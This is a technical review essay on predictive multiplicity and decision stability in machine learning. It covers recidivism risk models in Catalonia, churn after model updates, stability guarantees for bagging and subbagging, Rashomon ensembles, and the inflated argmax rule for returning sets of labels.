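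*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies prisoners in Catalonia, where a system called RisCanvi has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions since 2009. The data cover 17,542 releases and show whether each person returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Each model adds whole-number points for 43 risk factors and predicts a return if the total passes a threshold. Starting from ten models, Singh and Castillo searched for others whose error on the training data was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

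All 78 models made the same prediction for roughly 70% of these people. For the other 30%, more than 500 people, at least one model made a different prediction. Two models picked at random agreed in 91% of all cases, so they disagreed about 30% of the time within this contested group. Most of the contested cases were close to the models' thresholds.

Singh and Castillo also calculated how low agreement between the models could have been. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For 78 models with an average error rate of 35%, close to that of the starting models on the test set, agreement could be as low as 54%. The observed 91% is much higher because the models tend to be wrong about the same people.

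These figures could understate the problem. The search did not find every near-equal model, and finding more can only add contested cases. All 78 models were also trained on the same records. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) found in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that varying the training data as well as the settings reveals considerably more conflict. On COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of cases. An exhaustive search that found more than two million trees raised this only to 52%.

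A count of this kind does not distinguish between one disagreeing tree among two million and an even split. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose calculating a conflict ratio for each person. This is the share of models on the minority side, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5. They argue that reporting it would help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". This is their interpretation of the law, and the Act does not prescribe such a measure.

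The share of people affected varies widely between tasks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) trained groups of 50 neural networks on medical images, varying only the random starting values of the last layer within each group. The networks disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell images in one group and 50% of breast ultrasounds in another, though the ultrasound test set had only 156 images.

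### Is a model-dependent decision a wrong?

A lender can't defend refusing a loan by citing its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman take a more permissive view. As Lockfisch and colleagues report it, the two hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has some other right that requires reasons. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients do have such rights, including informed consent. Variety among models can also protect people, because if every lender used the same model, someone mistakenly refused by one lender would be refused by all of them.

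The effect of multiplicity on people's lives also depends on what happens after the prediction. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two ensembles of boosted trees, one trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. Each ensemble scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The ensembles were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one ensemble, chosen at random.

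Among applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is compatible with no effect. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 points, would raise someone's chance by roughly a quarter. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically, safeguards that are missing when a lender acts on the score alone.

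### Updates, explanations and removed options

Kedziora raises three practical worries about ensembles, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-documented worry is that a minor update changes decisions, which engineers call predictive churn. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, connect it to multiplicity by treating the Rashomon set as the models that might replace the current one. A better model can still make new mistakes. If correct answers rise from 900 to 910 in 1,000, the update may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 40. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the new errors "negative flips" and reports that they are most likely when an update adds labels.

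Low confidence in a prediction is only a partial warning that retraining would flip it. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared two ways to find such predictions on eight datasets. Training a second model on resampled data and checking where the two models disagree worked better on all eight than using the uncertainty in a single model's scores.

There is good evidence that updates flip decisions, but much less evidence that the flips do harm. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) argues that users who see predictions change may lose trust in a model even if it has improved, and that a model nobody trusts is useless. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure what users lose. Churn also affects single models, and churn rates count every changed label, including those where the ensemble members'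 own predictions also changed.

Kedziora only suspects that people who aren't experts will be confused when an ensemble's decision flips but no member's decision does. In the earlier loan example, no member switched from approval to rejection. The lender can still truthfully explain that one member's score for approval fell enough to bring the average below one half. The applicant may find that explanation unsatisfying, but anyone can check it.

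Stable decisions don't guarantee stable explanations either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for every case, though one was influenced by gender and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. The Catalan models mostly agreed about people but gave very different numbers of points to the same risk factors. For someone who wants to know why the system refused them, unstable explanations may be a more serious problem than unstable decisions.

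The remaining worry is that removing an option that was not chosen can change the ensemble's choice. Pennock and colleagues used stock-market networks to show that this happens with real data if the members vote again. Kedziora describes such ensembles as open to manipulation because whoever controls the list of options can influence the winner. But Kedziora gives no case of anyone exploiting this or being harmed by it, and an ensemble that keeps its original scores or votes avoids the problem.

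### Every usable rule draws a line

A defender of ensembles can object that these demands are too strict. A university with 500 places must reject the 501st-ranked applicant, however similar they are to the 500th. Any rule that gives definite answers will treat some nearly identical people differently, whether it comes from an ensemble, a single model or a committee.

That is true, but it only justifies having a threshold, not where the threshold is set. Some thresholds are much easier to defend than others. Singh and Castillo coded every risk factor so that a higher value meant more risk, and allowed no negative points, so progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's score. The threshold still separates similar people, but always in a direction that prison staff can explain, and the same constraint would rule out glitches.

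A decision is also easier to defend if retraining the model doesn't change it, as was the case for the 70% of people about whom all 78 models agreed. For the rest, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average starting model, this policy reduced the share of non-returners wrongly predicted to return from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of returners wrongly predicted not to return from 17.0% to 31.1%.

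The policy is an ensemble rule that predicts a return only if every model does. Its prediction can therefore change only if at least one model's prediction changes, which removes the puzzle about explanations. One weakness is that adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the outcome depends partly on how long the developers kept searching for models. The principle also fits only decisions that punish. Choosing the lowest risk score for a patient with a suspicious scan would resolve the doubt against the patient.

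Consistency also has limits as a goal, since a rule that refuses everyone satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models can agree and all be wrong, so a check for disagreement alone will miss those errors. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays on which every network in a group made the same mistake.

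The Catalan results show how common this can be. The lowest-risk policy predicts a return to prison only when all 78 models do, so its false alarms are the people who every model wrongly predicted would return. They made up 27.8% of those who stayed out of prison, or about 370 people. Because all 78 models agreed about them, comparing the models' predictions would not have singled them out for review.

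## Does averaging more models make decisions steadier?

When decisions depend on which model someone happened to train, people often train many models and average them. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one training record, but its effect on labels varies with the kind of model. For some kinds, the labels change far less often after retraining, and for others they change more often.

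### Steady scores and steady labels

Output stability and selection stability both describe what happens when someone deletes one of $n$ training records and trains again. Let $d_i$ be the distance between two lists of scores for the same input $x$, one from the model trained on all the records and the other from the model trained without record $i$. In the definition that Soloff and colleagues use, output stability at level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ requires, for every dataset of size $n$ and every input,

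$$\frac{\text{number of records with } d_i\ge\varepsilon}{n}\le\delta.$$

At most a share $\delta$ of the records can therefore move the scores by $\varepsilon$ or more. Selection stability at level $\delta$ instead compares $S$, the set of labels chosen with all the records, and $S_i$, the set chosen without record $i$:

$$\frac{\text{number of records for which } S \text{ and } S_i \text{ share no label}}{n}\le\delta.$$

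If the classifier always returns a single label, the two sets have nothing in common exactly when the label changes, so the left side is the share of records whose deletion would change the decision for $x$.

### How bagging limits one record's influence

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains each member on its own random sample of the data, called a bag. In the original version, from *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994), each bag contains $n$ records drawn with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The ensemble averages the members' predictions if they are numbers and takes a plurality vote if they are labels. Subbagging draws a smaller number of records, $m$, without replacement, often half the data.

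Suppose each bag holds half the data, and there are enough bags that random variation between them is negligible in the average. Any given record is then missing from half the bags, and deleting it wouldn't change the members trained on those bags. Let $a$ be the average score of the members trained with the record and $b$ the average of those trained without it. The ensemble's score is $(a+b)/2$. Deleting the record changes the score to $b$, a difference of $|a-b|/2$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this is at most 0.5.

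Very few records can have that much influence. Suppose each record enters a bag independently with probability one half. Each record's presence or absence then accounts for a variance of $((a-b)/2)^2$ among the members' scores, which is the square of its influence on the ensemble. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the squared influences of all the records add up to at most 1/4. One record could move the score by 0.5, or 25 records could each move it by 0.1, or 2,500 by 0.01.

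In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) proved a guarantee of this kind for any learning algorithm whose scores lie between 0 and 1. If each bag contains a share $p=m/n$ of the records, subbagging with unlimited bags has output stability for each score at every level that satisfies

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 6,115 records and half of them in each bag, at most 1.6% of the records can move a score by more than 0.05. Nobody can improve this bound much without assuming more about the algorithm, because Soloff and colleagues constructed algorithms that fail when $\delta\varepsilon^2$ is about $\pi$ times smaller.

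The guarantee does not protect against deleting the most influential record. One example is an algorithm that memorizes its data, giving a score of 1 to any input that appears in its training records and 0 to every other input. After subbagging with half the data, an input that appears once in the records has a score of 0.5, and deleting its record reduces the score to 0.

### Smoothing a threshold, and undoing it

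In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) showed how bagging affects a rule with a sharp threshold. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income is at least the average income in a sample of past borrowers. If an applicant's income equals the true average among all borrowers, a large sample's average is equally likely to fall above or below it, so the applicant is equally likely to be rejected or approved. With approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0, the variance of the decision is 1/4, and collecting more records doesn't reduce it.

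Bagging recalculates the average for each bag and reports the share of bags that would approve the applicant. Let $Z$ be the error of the original sample average, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution, and let $\Phi$ be that distribution's cumulative probability. For large samples,

$$\text{single rule: } \mathbf{1}\{Z\le 0\},\qquad \text{bagged rule: } \Phi(-Z).$$

The bagged score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original.

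But the lender still has to approve or refuse. If it approves when the bagged score is at least one half, the condition is $\Phi(-Z)\ge 1/2$, which holds exactly when $Z\le 0$. This is the original rule, so the variance is 1/4 again. The averaged score is a useful measure of how close the case is, but taking the argmax discards that information.

This exact return to the original decision is specific to such a simple rule. With more complicated models, averaging can also make the boundary less variable, which makes labels steadier, but cases near the boundary can still change label. In a test by Soloff and colleagues on photographs of clothing, 96.6% of the deletions they tried changed the subbagged ensemble's label for the worst-affected image.

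Averaging also helps less when the original prediction has no sharp threshold. Bühlmann and Yu found that it only slightly reduced the variance of a method that fits straight lines joined at a bend, because the method's predictions already change continuously.

### Sampling noise

Real ensembles have a limited number of members, so two ensembles trained on the same records can make different decisions because their members were trained on different random samples of those records. Suppose a randomly trained member has a 51% chance of voting to approve a particular applicant. With infinitely many members, a majority vote would always approve the applicant. An ensemble of 500 members averages 255 approval votes, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the count often falls below 250 and the applicant is rejected.

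| Members | Chance that approval gets less than half the votes | Chance that two independent ensembles disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 4% |

These figures split exact ties evenly between the two labels. For 500 members, the chance of disagreement is $2\times0.33\times0.67$, or about 44%. Reducing the chance of a wrong majority to 1% would take about 13,500 members. If the true share were 50.1% instead of 51%, it would take about 1.35 million, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share's distance from one half.

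Scores are much easier to steady than labels. With $B$ independent bags, the variance of an average of scores between 0 and 1 is at most $1/(4B)$. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) uses this bound to calculate how many bags are enough to make an average prediction nearly independent of the random seed. No fixed number of bags can make every label this stable, because the expected score can be arbitrarily close to the point where the label changes.

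A steady error rate can hide this noise. In *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap*, Lopes (2019) held the training data fixed and studied how an ensemble's error rate varies from run to run. With $t$ members, these fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, while earlier theory suggests that the average error rate approaches its limit faster, as $1/t$. Someone who watches only the average may therefore stop adding members too early. Lopes estimates the fluctuations by resampling the members of one trained ensemble, then predicts how many more members it needs. Even with enough members, the error rate may barely move between runs while many labels change, if new errors replace old ones.

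In the chemistry experiments in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, two neural networks trained on separate bootstrap samples of the same data differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on about 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Bagging five networks reduced the disagreement by 40% to 54% on all nine datasets, but averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different random starting values did not reduce it consistently.

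This comparison favours bagging. As the paper describes the method, each bagged ensemble drew five samples from the full training pool, which together cover about 99% of the records, while the five networks that shared one sample saw only about 63%. Two bagged ensembles therefore had almost the same data and differed mainly because of sampling noise. Averaging five independent scores reduces their typical fluctuation by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, which would cut disagreements near the boundary by about 55%, close to the observed reduction. The result is good evidence that bagging reduces sampling noise, but weaker evidence about how a bagged ensemble would respond to new data.

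### A test on causes of death

In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested when subbagging makes labels more stable and when it makes them less stable. Their main data come from verbal autopsies, interviews in which relatives describe a dead person's symptoms and medical history. The classifiers assign each death to one of five causes: cancers, cardiovascular disease, external injuries, infectious diseases or other. The researchers trained the classifiers on 6,115 deaths from India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, and tested them on 1,726 deaths from Dar es Salaam.

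Each subbagged ensemble had 500 bags, each containing half the training records. The researchers then changed the training data in three ways. They deleted a single record 500 times, choosing a different record each time. They also deleted larger groups of records 200 times, and drew 200 bootstrap samples as large as the original data. A test case's instability is the share of retrained models that label it differently from the original model.

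These are the results for deleting one record, with the figure for the original model first and the figure after subbagging second:

| Model | Mean instability | Worst-case instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.155 → 0.011 | 0.986 → 0.908 | 58.1% → 59.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 → 0.003 | 1.000 → 0.826 | 54.2% → 56.8% |
| Decision tree | 0.002 → 0.013 | 0.158 → 0.914 | 56.8% → 54.7% |
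| Heavily restricted decision tree | 0.000 → 0.003 | 0.004 → 0.794 | 41.4% → 49.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.082 → 0.980 | 51.7% → 51.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.210 → 0.720 | 59.3% → 60.4% |

Subbagging made the two unstable models much steadier and the four stable ones less steady. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the heavily restricted tree gained 8.5 percentage points in accuracy while its labels became less stable.

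The two unstable models' high starting figures may partly reflect randomness in training. Both models sample or shuffle the records at random, and the same seed produces different choices once the number of records changes. Deleting one record can therefore alter the whole training run, even if that record has little influence of its own.

Subbagging made the decision tree less stable when one record was deleted but more stable under bootstrap resampling, which changes much more of the data. Deleting one record changed about three or four of the 1,726 labels on average for the single tree and about 22 for the subbagged trees. Under bootstrap resampling, subbagging cut mean instability from 0.317 to 0.125, or from about 550 changed labels to about 215. Someone who expects to replace much of the data would therefore gain far more from subbagging than they would lose. For naive Bayes and for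 linear discriminant analysis, which separates labels with straight boundaries, the subbagged and original versions were about equally unstable under bootstrap resampling.

Edelhertz and colleagues attribute the harm to sampling noise. When they drew new bags for naive Bayes without changing the training data, instability was almost the same as after deleting a record. Worst-case instability was 0.985 with 2,500 bags, no better than the 0.980 with 500.

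A worst case close to 1 can arise when the original ensemble happens to give the less likely label in a near-tie, so that almost every retrained ensemble gives a different one. It doesn't mean that the label changes at random with each retraining. Among 1,726 test cases, this is likely to happen at least once. Adding bags reduces the number of cases at risk, but the worst case can stay just as bad as long as one remains.

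Averaging does not always make scores less stable. When Soloff and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 1,000 records, a single model trained on all of them was stable, while individual models trained on only 500 records were highly unstable. Averaging 10,000 of the 500-record models gave scores about as stable as the single model's. However, the simulation averaged 20 times as many models as the main cause-of-death experiments, and it didn't measure how stable the labels were.

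### Spreading influence more evenly

Bagging can also change which records matter. In *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, Grandvalet (2004) illustrates this with the median of 20 numbers, which is the average of the two middle values and gives no weight to the rest. The middle values differ from bag to bag, so bagging spreads the weight to neighbours of the original two.

Bagging can make a median more or less steady, depending on how reliable the values near it are. When all 20 numbers came from one normal distribution, bagging reduced the median's variance from 0.069 to 0.061. When each number had a 70% chance of coming from a distribution ten times as wide, bagging raised the variance from 1.121 to 1.544 because it gave more weight to unreliable values.

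Edelhertz and colleagues use this account to explain their results. If a few records have a large influence on a model, leaving them out of many bags reduces the effect of deleting them. If no record has much influence, there is little effect to reduce, and sampling noise dominates. Subbagging still made influence more equal in the stable models, but it raised total influence, so more equal influence doesn't guarantee stability.

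This explanation also suggests why bagging may not help against larger changes to the training data. A bag with half the data omits a given record half the time, but it omits all ten records in a particular group only about once in a thousand times. Nearly every member will therefore learn from some of the ten, and if those records push the model in the same direction, they could shift nearly all the members that way.

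### Averaging near-equal models

Different members can come from resampling, but also from the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally accurate models. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) reports that ensembles built from this set, called Rashomon ensembles, predict better than other kinds if the set is large enough, but that result doesn't show whether their decisions are steadier.

Edelhertz and colleagues tested the steadiness of ensemble decisions with decision trees, because software can list all the near-best trees for datasets with few features. Their credit data, from the scoring company FICO, had 7,844 training records. The software found 5,497 near-best trees, but these produced only 347 different sets of predictions. The researchers grouped those sets into 50 clusters, took a majority vote within each cluster, then took a final vote across the 50 results. Without the clustering, many nearly identical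 trees could have outvoted the others.

They also built a synthetic dataset and removed the training records near its boundary, so that many different trees would fit the remaining 204 records well. A third test used the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table gives mean instability, with the worst case in parentheses:

| Data and change | Single tree | Subbagging | Rashomon ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
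| Credit, 1,000 records deleted | 0.041 (0.590) | 0.005 (0.555) | 0.005 (0.615) |
| Synthetic, 25 records deleted | 0.275 (0.960) | 0.033 (0.860) | 0.080 (0.690) |
| COMPAS, bootstrap resampling | 0.091 (0.620) | 0.067 (0.570) | 0.052 (0.690) |

On the synthetic data, which the researchers had designed to favour the Rashomon ensemble, subbagging had lower mean instability, but the Rashomon ensemble had lower worst-case instability. On COMPAS, both results were reversed.

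A Rashomon ensemble limits influence differently, because the possible trees are fixed in advance and deleting a record changes only which of them are accurate enough to belong. Trees that qualify both before and after the deletion make the same predictions, so only those that enter or leave can directly change the vote. This method adds no sampling noise, and repeating it on unchanged data gave identical labels. It can still make a stable model less stable if trees near the accuracy limit enter or leave. Sampling the Rashomon set instead of listing it in full, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, reintroduces randomness, so two such ensembles can disagree about the same case.

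Greater disagreement among the members did not reliably make the ensemble more stable. When the researchers changed a setting that penalizes complicated trees, average disagreement between pairs of trees on the synthetic data rose from 22% to 24%, yet the ensemble's mean instability nearly doubled, from 0.080 to 0.151. Averaging can't make decisions steadier when the members always agree, but the amount of disagreement poorly predicts how much averaging will help.

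### Retraining and changed inputs

The type of averaging has to suit the change in the data. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) extends the guarantee for bagging to a wider class of methods. Averaging over bags protects against deleted records, and averaging over randomly added noise protects against corrupted ones. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) analyses linear regressions trained on random subsets of both records and features, and finds that averaging them removes the instability of the individual regressions.

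These results compare predictions for the same input before and after a change in the training data. Bagging often also helps when the training data stay fixed and the input changes, because trees trained on different bags have thresholds in different places, so one large step in the score becomes many small ones. But the guarantee for deleted records doesn't cover changes to the input.

The memorizing algorithm shows why. After subbagging with half the data, it gives a score of 0.5 to an input that appears once in the training records and 0 to any input that doesn't appear, however close it is to one that does. For any one input, at most one of the $n$ training records can change the score by 0.5 when deleted, so the ensemble is very steady under retraining. But even the smallest change to an input memorized from a single record drops the score from 0.5 to 0, and adding more bags doesn't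 prevent this.

A model can also be very sensitive to retraining even if changing its inputs never changes its decisions. Suppose a lender's model ignores the applicant and always returns the more common decision in its training data, with ties counting as refusals. No change to an application can alter the result. But if the data contain 501 approvals and 500 refusals, deleting any one approval and retraining makes the model refuse everyone.

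## Does returning several labels remove the jump?

Returning several labels removes jumps from one answer to a contradictory one. The answer can still change abruptly from "coat" to "coat or dress", and the original jump can return if someone has to pick a single label.

Soloff and colleagues designed the inflated argmax to handle near-ties that remain after averaging. This rule returns every label that could have a clear lead after a small change in the scores. If one label is already far enough ahead, the rule returns only that label.

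### How the rule chooses labels

Suppose an ensemble has averaged its members' scores into a list $w$, with one score $w_j$ for each label $j$. A positive number $\varepsilon$ sets how large a change still counts as small. Each label has a region of clear wins, which contains every list of scores in which that label leads all the others by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$:

$$R_j^{\varepsilon}=\left\{v:\ v_j\ge \max_{\ell\ne j}v_\ell+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right\}.$$

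The rule returns each label whose region is less than $\varepsilon$ away from $w$:

$$\operatorname{argmax}^{\varepsilon}(w)=\{j:\ \operatorname{dist}(w,R_j^{\varepsilon})<\varepsilon\}.$$

The distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

With two labels, only the gap matters. Let label 1 lead label 2 by $g$. For label 2 to win clearly, it must close this gap and then build a lead of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference between the two scores must change by $g+\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. The shortest way is to lower one score and raise the other by half that amount each, which covers a distance of

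$$\frac{g+\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}}=\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This is less than $\varepsilon$ exactly when $g<\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. Label 1 always qualifies, because its region is only $\varepsilon/2$ away even at a tie. The rule therefore returns both labels when $g<\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ and only label 1 otherwise.

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, this limit is about 0.035. In the three-tree example, the averages were (0.4000, 0.3967, 0.2033) for $x_1$ and (0.4000, 0.4033, 0.1967) for $x_2$. Classes 1 and 2 are only 0.0033 apart for both inputs, while class 3 is about 0.2 behind, well over the limit. The inflated argmax therefore returns classes 1 and 2 for both inputs, whereas soft voting switched from class 1 to class 2.

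### Three labels

Three probabilities add up to 1, so each list of them is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one label. The plain argmax divides the triangle into three areas that meet in the middle. The inflated argmax shrinks these areas towards the corners and returns two labels in the strips between them and all three in the centre.

Each strip is exactly $\varepsilon$ wide, so a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ cannot change the output from "coat" alone to "dress" alone. The central area is a Reuleaux triangle, a curved triangle that is $\varepsilon$ wide in every direction. The area for "coat" alone is also at least $\varepsilon$ away from the area for "dress or shirt".

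It is harder for a label to qualify if it must overtake two others. Suppose "coat" and "dress" both average 0.345 and "shirt" averages 0.310. If only one label were 0.035 ahead of "shirt", the rule would barely include "shirt". Here, making "shirt" the clear winner means lowering two scores instead of one, which changes the scores more overall. To be included, "shirt" would have to be less than 0.026 behind, so the rule returns only "coat" and "dress".

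A program can find the set without measuring any distances. It first finds the level $c$ that satisfies

$$\Big(\sum_j (w_j-c)_+\Big)^2+\sum_j (w_j-c)_+^2=\varepsilon^2,$$

where $(w_j-c)_+$ is the amount by which a score exceeds $c$, or zero if it doesn't. It then returns every label whose score is above

$$t=c+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}-\sum_j (w_j-c)_+.$$

For $x_1$, $c$ is about 0.378 and $t$ is about 0.373. The scores of classes 1 and 2 exceed $t$, but the score of class 3 does not. Once the program has sorted the scores, it only has to solve a quadratic equation to find $c$.

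### Why nearby scores share a label

In their central theorem, Soloff and colleagues prove that if two lists of scores are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the sets returned for them share at least one label. Their proof is long, but the idea is easier to see with the simpler fixed-margin rule, which returns every label whose score is less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ below the highest.

Suppose the sets this rule returns for two lists have no label in common, and "coat" has the highest score in the first list and "dress" in the second. The second set doesn't include "coat", so "dress" leads "coat" by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ in the second list. For the same reason, "coat" leads "dress" by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ in the first. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ from one list to the other, so the lists are at least $\varepsilon$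 apart.

Soloff and colleagues also prove that no comparable rule returns a single label more often than the inflated argmax. Comparable rules treat all labels alike, always include the highest-scoring label, and return overlapping sets for lists of scores less than $\varepsilon$ apart. If such a rule returns only "coat", it must return only "dress" after the two labels swap scores. These answers share no label, so the two lists must be at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The distance between the lists is $\sqrt{2}$ times the difference between the two scores, so "coat" must have led by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. The inflated argmax returns a single label whenever the lead is that large.

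The fixed-margin rule does too, so this result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated rule. The two differ only when three or more labels are close, and then the inflated argmax sometimes returns a smaller set but never a larger one. In a simulation with random scores and $\varepsilon=0.1$, its sets were on average 78% as large as the fixed-margin sets with 25 labels, and 48% as large with 100. With 100 labels the average score is only 0.01, so a margin of 0.07 admits many labels with little support. With two labels the rules return the same sets, and the fixed margin is much easier to explain to a loan applicant.

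A more familiar option is top-$k$, which always returns the $k$ highest-scoring labels. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, point out that top-$k$ is unstable when far more than $k$ labels nearly tie and returns needlessly large sets when fewer than $k$ do. A top-2 rule can switch to two entirely different labels only if four are nearly tied, but it returns a second label even when a photograph clearly shows a coat.

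They also compared the rules on a scientific problem. The task was to find which proteins are linked, using data on 11 proteins in 759 cells, and they treated each candidate network of links as a label. When the ensemble returned only its most frequent network, deleting one cell changed the answer in 11.2% of cases. With either top-2 or the inflated argmax, the sets returned before and after the deletion had no network in common in 0.8% of cases. Top-2 always returned two networks, while the inflated argmax returned 1.58 on average.

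### What bagging adds

The theorem about shared labels only helps if deleting a training record moves the scores by less than $\varepsilon$. Bagging ensures this for most records. If each bag contains a share $p$ of the $n$ records and there are $L$ labels, subbagging with the inflated argmax has selection stability

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 60,000 records, ten labels, half the records in each bag and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\delta$ is about 0.006. For any input, at most 360 records (0.6%) could cause a contradiction if someone deleted one of them and retrained.

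Like the guarantee for scores, this one holds for any learning algorithm but assumes infinitely many bags. With $B$ bags, it becomes

$$\delta=\frac{1-1/L}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{16e^2}{B}\right).$$

For 1,000 bags, this gives a bound of about 43, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only with about 43,000 bags, and getting it down to twice the ideal figure takes about 7 million.

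Adrian and colleagues say that users should choose the instability they can tolerate and solve the formula for $\varepsilon$, rather than tune it. With little data, this can leave many cases undecided. Even with ideal bagging, a lender with 1,000 records and a tolerance of 1% would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22. The rule would then return "approve or refuse" for every applicant whose average score for approval is between 0.42 and 0.58.

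Edelhertz and colleagues expect most users to rely on trial and error instead. Adrian and colleagues did something similar in the protein experiment, where they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 so that the instability would match top-2's. With their 10,000 bags, the formula would have given a vacuous bound of about 69.

### The test on photographs of clothing

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale photographs in ten clothing categories. They trained neural networks on 60,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000. The subbagged ensemble had 1,000 members, each trained on half the data, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.05. They then deleted 500 training photographs, one at a time, and recorded how often each test photograph's new set shared no label with the old one.

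| Method | Worst-case instability | Average set size | Correct single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 1.000 | 1.000 | 87.9% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 1.000 | 1.015 | 87.3% |
| Subbagging, argmax | 0.966 | 1.000 | 89.3% |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 0.000 | 1.018 | 88.6% |

Only combining subbagging with the inflated argmax protected the worst-affected photograph. With both, none of the 500 random deletions produced a contradictory set for any of the 10,000 test photographs. This result comes from the experiment, since the guarantee gives no useful bound for 1,000 bags. For any one photograph, it is still compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 0.6%.

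Under this rule, the ensemble returned the correct label alone for only about 70 fewer photographs, and it still did so more often than the single network. At most 1.8% of photographs got more than one label, and these were mostly hard cases. When the rule returned several labels including the correct one, the correct label had the highest score only 47% of the time. For top-2, the figure was 92%, so its second label was usually unnecessary.

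Soloff and colleagues also tried other rules that return sets, such as adding labels until their scores total at least 0.8. These rules returned larger sets and fewer correct single labels, but several did better on a measure that gives generous credit for a correct label within a set. The comparison did not measure how stable the sets from these other rules were.

The relative importance of bagging and the inflated argmax may depend on what causes the instability. Sargsyan (2026), in *The Geometry of Algorithmic Stability*, distinguishes random variation from cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In an artificial test built around such cycles, rules like the inflated argmax were perfectly stable, while bagging failed. Cycles were negligible in a standard digit-recognition task, which fits the success of averaging on such tasks, but substantial when Sargsyan chose among models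 under fairness constraints on real data.

### The set can still change abruptly

Sets of labels are discrete, just as single labels are, so any rule that doesn't always return the same set must still jump somewhere. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, "coat" becomes "coat or dress" when the gap between their scores drops below about 0.035, however small the last change was. The inflated argmax replaces the argmax's single boundary at the tie with two, one on either side.

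Soloff and colleagues concede that requiring only one shared label may seem "too mild". They defend the requirement by treating each set as a claim that it contains the true label. Two sets that share a label, such as "coat" and "coat or dress", can both be right, while sets that share none, such as "coat" and "dress", contradict each other. Ordinary classifiers often fail to meet even this requirement.

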